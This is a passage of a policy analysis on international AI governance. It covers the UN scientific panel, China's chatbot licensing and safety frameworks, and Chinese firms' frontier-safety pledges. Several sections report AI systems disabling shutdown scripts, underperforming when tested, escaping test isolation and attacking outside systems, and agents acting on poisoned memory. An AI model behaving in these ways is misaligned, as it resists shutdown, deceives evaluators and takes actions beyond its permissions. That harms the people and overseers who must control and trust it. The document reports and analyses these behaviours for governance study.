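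China, the United States and Germany have two members each, the most the rules allow. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song, who has led an AI institute in Shanghai. The American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university computer scientists. India's member is Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The African members come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

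Nationality is a rough guide to a member's experience. Rita Orji of Nigeria has taught in Canada for years, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon. They may know their home countries well, but they have worked with the laboratories and budgets of rich countries. The nationality limit also restricts American citizens more than American companies. Oweke counted four members who work mainly for large US technology firms, and neither of the panel's two Americans is among them.

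On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and European countries voted in favour (Desmarais, 2026). The American delegate, who had asked for the vote, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should return to its core missions instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the panel is not allowed to recommend policy, so her objection makes more sense as a fear of what the UN might do with the panel's findings.

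Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over his reported links to a state-owned bank and other Russian institutions. The UN's account gives no reasons for the positions of Paraguay or Tunisia. In its speech, China asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", while the European Union asked the panel's members to uphold scientific excellence and independence.

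### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue of 6 and 7 July 2026 drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, far more governments took part than had signed the Bletchley declaration.

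The organisers arranged the discussions around four themes: AI's social and economic implications, AI divides, safety and the compatibility of national rules, and human rights.

The Group of 77 worried about whether its members could take part in the dialogue. In April it asked what had happened to the travel support mentioned in resolution 79/325, which governments had only encouraged donors to fund. The Group also asked for interpretation, more time for ministers' speeches and the panel's report, and no simultaneous sessions.

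The Group didn't get all of this. According to the published timetable, the session on bridging AI divides ran at the same time as the one on social and economic implications on the first afternoon, so a delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between two of the subjects that matter most to the Group. Governments had two hours for their high-level speeches that day, or about 44 seconds for each of the 163 delegations, and the panel had an hour to present its findings.

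Catastrophic risk got little room in the result. The UN's digital technology office, in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

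None of the four areas of convergence mentions catastrophe or loss of control, while one is devoted to the AI divide and the first also includes "capacity, not access alone". This fits the Group's argument that AI is first a development question. It is weaker evidence that delegates dismissed frontier risk, because a list of areas of convergence leaves out whatever governments disagreed about, and the United States rejects international rules on the subject. The list also omits some of the Group's requests from April, including those on coercive measures, the environment and the proposed Global Fund for AI.

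### Whether a wider membership changed the findings

If including more developing countries affects the UN panel's conclusions, they should differ from those of a body with fewer developing countries in charge. The obvious comparison is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, sat on the advisory panel for its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but they gave only technical feedback. Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility for the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat.

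The two reports do differ in emphasis. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has separate sections on the concentration of AI development and on the AI divide. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel warned that such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". It defined the divide as a gap in the ability to influence AI, not just in access to it. It also said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

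Bengio and colleagues noted that AI use is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Their report has an eight-page section on loss of control but no section on market concentration or the AI divide, although India's technology minister mentioned concentration of power in a foreword.

The panel covered loss of control much more briefly but in equally serious language. It wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It reported laboratory cases in which systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and said that current oversight could not adequately deal with models that hide their intentions. In September the panel added a real attack to this laboratory evidence when it described OpenAI's escaped agents. That is the panel's most striking evidence so far, but it appeared in a short brief, and Oweke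 says briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

The July document raised both concerns, and news reports emphasized different ones. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) described concentration as the document's central concern, while eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* put catastrophe in the headline.

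The two groups' differing scopes explain the difference in emphasis better than the panel's membership does. Governments asked the panel to cover opportunities, risks and impacts, while Bengio and colleagues narrowed the safety report to risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN panel. The report's first edition, in January 2025, had sections on both market concentration and the global divide in AI research, so a Bletchley body had covered these subjects before the UN panel existed. Bengio also leads both groups, and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, who sit on the UN panel, were senior advisers to the safety report.

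Inclusion may have made more difference to the panel's choice of examples. The panel reported that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also noted that safeguards designed for English may miss a mobile-money scam in an East African language. One member, Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, specialises in technology for African languages. A panel without such a specialist could have cited the same research but would have been less likely to look for it.

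About half of the panel's members come from developing countries, and the panel published a warning about loss of control with their broad agreement. This counts against the fear that a panel with many such members would play down frontier risk. It also makes that risk harder to describe as a purely Western concern, although the members speak for themselves and not for their governments.

### Expertise, staff and computing power

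One worry is that regional balance reduces the panel's expertise. The rules set no regional quotas, but they do limit how many members can share a nationality, which can exclude people with relevant expertise. American institutions produced more than half of the notable models in 2025, while Americans hold 5% of the seats. A third or fourth American might have known more about training frontier models than some of the people appointed.

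Geographic balance probably cut the panel's technical expertise only slightly, since Guterres had about 65 candidates for every seat, including plenty of strong ones, and the panel can consult outsiders. The demand for a mix of disciplines probably reduced the number of frontier specialists more than geography did. Ressa is a journalist, Sonia Livingstone of Britain studies children's use of digital media, and Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium is a philosopher. Their expertise is useful on deepfakes or child safety, but less useful for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

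The opposite worry, that seats change little without resources, is more serious. The panel has to rely on the UN's "existing resources" for secretariat support and, Oweke noted, its members meet mostly online and have to devise their own procedures. They first met on 3 March and published their report on 1 July, and parts of it look rushed. In the summary they say that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but in the body they limit the claim to the United States and give the year as 1940.

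The panel also cannot check the companies' claims for itself. It reported that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and its own job is to synthesise existing research. The panel acknowledged that this research comes largely from rich, English-speaking countries. A Ugandan member can point out that nobody has studied how an AI agent behaves in Luganda, but the panel has no laboratory to do the study.

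This resembles Png's "paradox of participation". The power to commission studies, which the Group requested in February 2025, would have addressed part of the problem if the studies were funded. Governments can reconsider the panel's terms during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

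## How China regulates AI at home

Since 2023, China has asked the UN for a system that tests AI according to its level of risk. At home, it already makes companies test chatbots before releasing them to the public. But these compulsory tests mainly cover what the chatbot writes, while China's warnings about losing control of AI appear in non-binding guidance.

China has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes most of the binding rules, often with other ministries. Each rule covers one kind of service or problem.

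### From ethics review to launch

A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to train its own model and offer the public a general chatbot would face its first legal check before it has a product. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. An earlier draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. A small company can pay an outside centre to do the review, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. China's general research ethics rules of 2023 already singled out models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous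 decision systems used where safety is at stake. An advanced agent might count as one of these decision systems, but that would depend on its use and not on how capable the model is.

The start-up then has to follow the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. It needs lawful sources for its training data and a legal basis for using personal information. Its chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, endangers national security or damages the country's image. The same clause bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and pornography. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company develops and uses internally.

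The start-up must then undergo a security assessment, which the CAC requires for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that covers almost every public chatbot. The start-up tests itself against a document that the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks in five groups, from political content to the theft of trade secrets. The start-up needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it draws 1,000 at random, at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

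The start-up sends its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model themselves and pass the application to Beijing. The procedure is called "filing" in Chinese, but it works like a licence, because the company can't launch the service until the CAC accepts the filing. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that builds its chatbot on another company's approved model can use a shorter local procedure.

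Algorithm registration, required since 2022, is a separate and lighter duty. Within ten working days of launch, the start-up must tell the CAC what kind of algorithm it uses, what the algorithm is for and how the company assessed the algorithm's safety. This gives officials a register of which companies run which algorithms, but officials don't have to test the algorithms.

### Labels, companions and penalties

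Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with both a notice people can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms have to look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical details.

If the start-up's chatbot offers "continuous emotional interaction", it also comes under the rules on AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. Educational tutors and office assistants are exempt. The company may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and it needs a parent's consent for users under 14. It must provide different modes for different age groups. AI Safety in China reported that officials dropped a demand in the draft that a human take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal.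 The company must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is China's first national statute of its kind to cover AI governance. Its AI clause creates no detailed duties, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, but it gives later AI rules a firmer legal basis. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security breaches to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

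The CAC can order a company that breaks the generative AI measures to suspend its service. This power is a version of the "pause button" that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, described to the Security Council in 2023, but it applies only to services open to the public. None of these rules mentions stopping a training run.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials discuss the more extreme dangers in a framework that TC260 publishes each September under the CAC's guidance. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) notes that the committee wrote the first version, dated 9 September 2024, partly to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework is therefore the domestic counterpart of the text that China sent to the UN.

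TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

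TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September 2026, described some of this as already happening. The committee wrote that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It said people need to watch whether the speed and direction of development will exceed human foresight and control. The summary above Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) softened the claim about self-acceleration to a trend AI "may" show.

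TC260 also cited industry reports that some models had disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and that others had deliberately done worse when they noticed someone was testing them. It added that models trying to raise their test scores had escaped isolation and broken into real outside systems. TC260 named no company, but the last case closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer.

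TC260 distinguished between problems with AI agents' permissions, planning, tools and memory. For example, an agent might use access it should never have had, or act on a false record that an attacker planted in its memory. The committee also warned that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal could attack another computer system without being told to. It added an appendix of about ten pages on managing these risks.

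The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 grades an AI system's risk by where it is used, how intelligent it is and how many people use it, and says safeguards should match the grade. This suits ordinary products, since a system used in a hospital needs stronger safeguards than one used in a video game. It is less suited to the risks from the most advanced models, because a very capable model can be dangerous even in a laboratory with a dozen users. The intelligence criterion could cover that case, but it is only one of the three.

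On catastrophic risk, the committee promises only to "actively study" guidelines that countries could agree on, in a paragraph that calls innovation and development the first priority. It also lists technology monopolies, export controls and other "unilateral coercive measures" as a safety risk, since they could cut off supplies of chips and software. These measures are also China's main complaint at the UN.

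Version 3.0 is voluntary guidance, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). That gives companies some reason to follow it, because they need the same regulator to approve their chatbots. But the regulator can't fine a company just for ignoring the guidance, and the tests that support it are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacks regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

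### A licence that mostly tests content

China's position can seem hypocritical. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes their test, much as the kind of licensing authority Yoshua Bengio proposed could hold back a frontier model. If Washington made Chinese chatbots pass a test of political content before Americans could use them, China would almost certainly call that a barrier.

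But China's test has a different purpose from the ones Bengio wants. Visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 found that regulators still concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues. Graylin's contacts said officials paid little attention to the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. Laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance with the rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. These are impressions from conversations at a trade fair, but they fit the text of the binding rules.

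In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Questions about politics and discrimination could not have revealed this behavior, because they test only a model's answers, not what the model does when it has tools.

Some Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls leave them less computing power for safety tests. The controls may reduce testing somewhat, but a company that can get enough chips to train a frontier model can probably get enough to test it if a regulator insists.

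China's approach shows signs of change, mostly outside the binding rules. In February 2026 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT published results only on hallucinations and coding models in 2025, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. None of the reported provisions requires agents to pass a test before release.

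Chinese officials may think the danger is less urgent. Before the summer of 2026, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China). In September, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) still described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

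China's experience also suggests that requiring approval before release need not entrench established AI companies. China requires such approval, yet Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models, a figure Thorbecke cited, and Moonshot was founded only in 2023. Frontier licensing could still harm newcomers, because thorough tests for biological misuse would cost more than a bank of political questions.

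### China's UN statements and its domestic practice

China objects to rules that a few countries write for others and to measures that shut countries out. It has never objected to state regulation itself, so regulating AI at home is consistent with the core of its case at the UN. But parts of its domestic practice conflict with other things it has said or supported there.

| What China has said or supported at the UN | What it does at home | Consistent? |
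|---|---|---|
| A few countries should not impose their rules on others | Applies its AI measures to services in mainland China | Yes |
| Every country may choose its own AI path and products | Decides which chatbots its public may use | Yes, because China claims this right for states |
| Countries should test AI according to risk levels | Requires content tests and leaves tests for loss of control to guidance | Only partly |
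| Private-sector governance should not replace governance by states | Relies largely on companies to assess catastrophic risk | Only partly |
| Countries should not overstretch national security | Keeps out services partly for political content that it treats as a security threat | No, where this excludes foreign companies |
| The business environment for AI should be non-discriminatory | Makes approval harder for foreign companies | No |
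| AI should respect human rights | Makes chatbots censor political speech | No |

China's rules at home contradict its positions at the UN most clearly on human rights. China co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024, in which governments agreed to stop using AI systems that can't comply with international human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information, but a chatbot required to protect China's image can't always answer truthfully about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China's diplomats would reply that each state may balance rights against public order. Even so, it is hard to read the declaration as allowing a government to make chatbots put the country's image ahead of the truth.

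China's written AI rules apply to Chinese and foreign companies alike. But in late 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies such as Apple would face a long and difficult approval process unless they worked with Chinese partners. It is fair to hold China to the "non-discriminatory business environment" it called for at the UN in July 2024.

Ma Zhaoxu's complaint about national security concerned controls that cut off other countries' access to technology, and a filing rule in Beijing doesn't stop Kenya or Brazil from building anything. The draft export controls of October 2026 would affect buyers abroad, so they are a better test of his complaint.

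China's foreign ministry also dismissed calls to slow frontier AI as "fearmongering" in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), the same month TC260 warned about self-improving models. The two statements don't contradict each other, because a government can believe in the danger and still oppose a slowdown. But the ministry can't reasonably treat the fear itself as foreign propaganda when China's own standards committee has put it in writing.

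### What a binding frontier rule would require

A binding frontier-risk rule would apply to a model because of its abilities or the computing power behind it, whether or not the public can use it. The developer would have to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or resistance to shutdown, and a regulator could stop the model's training, internal use or release if it failed. No Chinese rule in force does all of this. Officials can refuse a model under the filing procedure, but the procedure assesses the wrong risks. CAICT's benchmark assesses more relevant ones, but no developer has to pass it.

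The quickest way to create such a rule would be to add the benchmark's questions to the CAC's filing test. The CAC already has the staff, the procedure and the power to reject models, but the rule would not cover models that companies keep for internal use. Another way would be to issue a mandatory national standard, like the one on labels. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 and has since proposed eight standards on agents. But most Chinese technical standards are voluntary, and TC260 hasn't announced that these will be mandatory.

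A national law could become China's most far-reaching AI regulation. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500 found no official draft. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Scholars have written several drafts. One, from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control, according to AI Safety in China. A group at Nanjing University prefers a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the details to regulators. But two articles in state media in April argued against a unified law for now, one on the grounds that conditions were not yet ripe.

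China's leaders have at least said that law should play a part. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. TC260 repeated that list almost exactly in version 3.0. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for a slowdown (jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*). A general AI law is under study, but no official text or timetable shows that it would contain a binding frontier-risk rule.

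An AI law that applied abroad would make it much harder for China's diplomats at the UN to object when other countries apply their own rules to foreign developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, translated in AGORA, would cover AI activities abroad that may affect China's national security or public interests, as well as those in China. The United States and the European Union claim similar reach for some of their own laws.

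## Chinese companies and officials in frontier safety pledges

China's binding rules leave out most frontier risks, so its voluntary pledges are better evidence of how much of the frontier-risk agenda it accepts. The government has signed some international texts and declined others. Most of the companies that made pledges signed a Chinese version.

### What the government signed and declined

China signed the Bletchley declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, in November 2023. Its delegate, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI, the central principle of the Global AI Governance Initiative. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that China regards the Initiative as complementary to the declaration, which it often praises.

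Six months later, in Seoul, China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement in which 27 countries and the European Union said they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed, so developing countries as a group did not share China's reluctance. China doesn't appear to have given a reason, but it was still interested in the subject. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published a week before the summit, listed a joint statement with France on AI governance and plans for talks between governments among China's recent steps.

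China signed again in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. But the Paris statement was mostly about access, sustainability and work, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention risk. Since Bletchley, the Chinese government has signed only summit texts that call for little action on catastrophic risk.

China was also not on the launch list of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September 2026, and it did not join the Paris Call in November. There seems to be no official explanation for either absence. Zhang reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson said on 15 September that China takes AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing it. That would explain China's absence from the Paris Call better than its absence from the appeal, which is addressed to UN members. The ministry also called proposals to slow frontier AI "fearmongering"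 that September, so China's objections may not be only procedural.

### The company pledges

Zhipu, a start-up now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Two more Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body guided by the industry ministry, organised the commitments, and the ministry's research institute, CAICT, announced them. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the commitments. He thought Chinese officials find it easier to adopt a foreign idea once it has a domestic version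 with its own history.

The two texts differ most on what a company must do with bad test results.

| Promise | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking or tricking a model to find out what harm it can do) | Yes, for severe and novel threats | Yes, for severe threats |
| Transparency | Report what models can and can't do, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Report what models can and can't do |
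| Thresholds | Define the level of risk that would be intolerable | None |
| Duty to stop | Don't develop or release a model if safeguards can't keep it below the thresholds | None |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model parameters from theft | A fuller set of security requirements |
| Open-source projects | No separate promise | Adopt suitable safety measures |

A Chinese signatory could therefore find in testing that its model gives useful help with a nerve agent, release it anyway and still have kept its promise to test. A Seoul signatory would have to fix the problem or stop, although it would be applying a threshold it had set itself.

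Singer suggested that red lines looked too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wanted growth from AI and was still trying to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology industry. The line on open-source projects also makes commercial sense, because Chinese companies compete best in open source.

The Alliance's signatories renewed the pledge in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then China's best-known AI company, did not sign. It does not seem to have explained why, and it may have objected to the new wording or simply not got round to signing.

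### Evidence on compliance

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than the Chinese ones because they required each company to publish a framework by February 2025. AI Frontiers wrote later that year that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Z.ai still had not published a framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

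Other signatories did better, but not all complied. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. Twenty companies had signed by then, so even if all 12 were signatories, up to eight had not published a framework. G42 published one; it is based in the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to the Group of 77. The frameworks also vary in what they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American organisation that evaluates models, notes that Nvidia and Canada's Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing on catastrophic risks.

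For its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F. The scores below use the American scale, where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
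| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

All three Chinese companies scored lower than the four American leaders, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which both signed at Seoul. The reviewers thought the Chinese grades mostly reflected China's regulation rather than the companies' own efforts, and said that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

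The index is somewhat biased towards companies that disclose a lot. Z.ai and the top four companies answered the institute's survey, and the others did not. The institute also campaigned for the 2023 pause, so a company that rejects its priorities will score badly. But the seven graders included Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher who also helps lead China's AI safety association.

The leading Western AI companies have retreated on the promise that matters most for catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. China's diplomats could fairly ask why a Chinese company should accept a duty to pause that American companies are abandoning. Still, outsiders can notice the American companies' retreat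 because those companies published their frameworks, whereas Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published none.

A count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese companies disclose even less. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available by launch. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

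These figures count only published results, and the companies may have run many tests privately. Chinese companies also have to send test results to the internet regulator before they launch a public chatbot. The count starts three years before the pledge. If it includes many small variants of the same model, which companies seldom test separately, 3.6% understates how often they disclose results for their most capable models. The summary gives no equivalent figure for American companies. It is harder to excuse having only nine results available by launch, because a pledge to be open about a model's limits is most useful to people deciding whether to adopt it.

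Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests AI models and gives each a risk index, which is higher for models with more dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. An early report, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that over a year the highest index any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risk, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risk. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. For cyberattacks, the indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early on and then fell, which suggests that their developers had improved the safeguards.

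The improvement has been uneven. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were getting better while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method may account for part of the jump.

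### Shanghai AI Lab's thresholds

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia that includes the thresholds missing from the companies' pledge. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, AI systems that do AI research without control, and collusion between systems. For each danger, the framework has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable level. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and limit who can use the model. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, release or both.

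The lab and Concordia also tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. AI Frontiers considered the testing a significant step because Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to strategic deception or to help with biological weapons. The lab used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Chinese researchers have written a framework that includes a duty to stop, and a state-backed institute put its name to it. But Alibaba and DeepSeek don't have to follow the framework, and their own pledge doesn't refer them to it.

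### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Zeng Yi's association, known as CnAISDA, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, stronger language than the Chinese government signed at any summit after Bletchley.

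CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, among them Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Some members test models, but the association itself does not. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, AI Frontiers reported, although an official from China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government supported it. Given the lack of a Chinese website, the association was presumably not trying to regulate Chinese companies.

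In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reached a similar conclusion from dozens of interviews. They thought CnAISDA's experts were sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. They also noted that CnAISDA lets China discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the forum it usually chooses.

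China had some reason to feel shut out of those discussions. The international network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the European Union founded in November 2024 included Kenya but not China. In March 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, another CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist. The listing still allows conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage American researchers who were unsure what they could legally share.

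CnAISDA held the first plenary session on AI safety at the 2025 Shanghai conference. There, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

### Whether DeepSeek and Moonshot briefed the Security Council

Chinese companies nearly took part in the Security Council's discussion of frontier AI on 23 September 2026. The day before, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would speak alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang, also citing Reuters, named Moonshot as another speaker and quoted Chinese experts who welcomed the news. One, the economist Liu Gang, said it might reflect a broader recognition that AI governance needs every major technology player.

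The two Chinese companies almost certainly did not speak at the Security Council. Zhang's article was published at 9.11 a.m. New York time on the day of the meeting and described the briefing only as expected. Afterwards, Shang and Tan named only Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face as invited speakers. The News International and Xinhua's English report mentioned no Chinese company, and Xinhua, as China's state news agency, is very unlikely to have left them out if they had spoken.

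None of these reports explains what happened. The companies may have declined, Beijing may have stopped them, France may have changed the list, or Reuters' sources may have been wrong. Only some of these explanations would count as exclusion. Reports of Fu Cong's speech that day include no complaint about the missing companies.

### Whether joining shows acceptance

The evidence mostly suggests that taking part in talks was not enough for China to accept the frontier-risk agenda. If it were, China should have accepted the strictest terms where it had the most control over the text. But the December 2024 commitments, which a Chinese industry body wrote under the guidance of a Chinese ministry, contain neither thresholds nor a duty to stop. The government also attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but didn't sign their statement.

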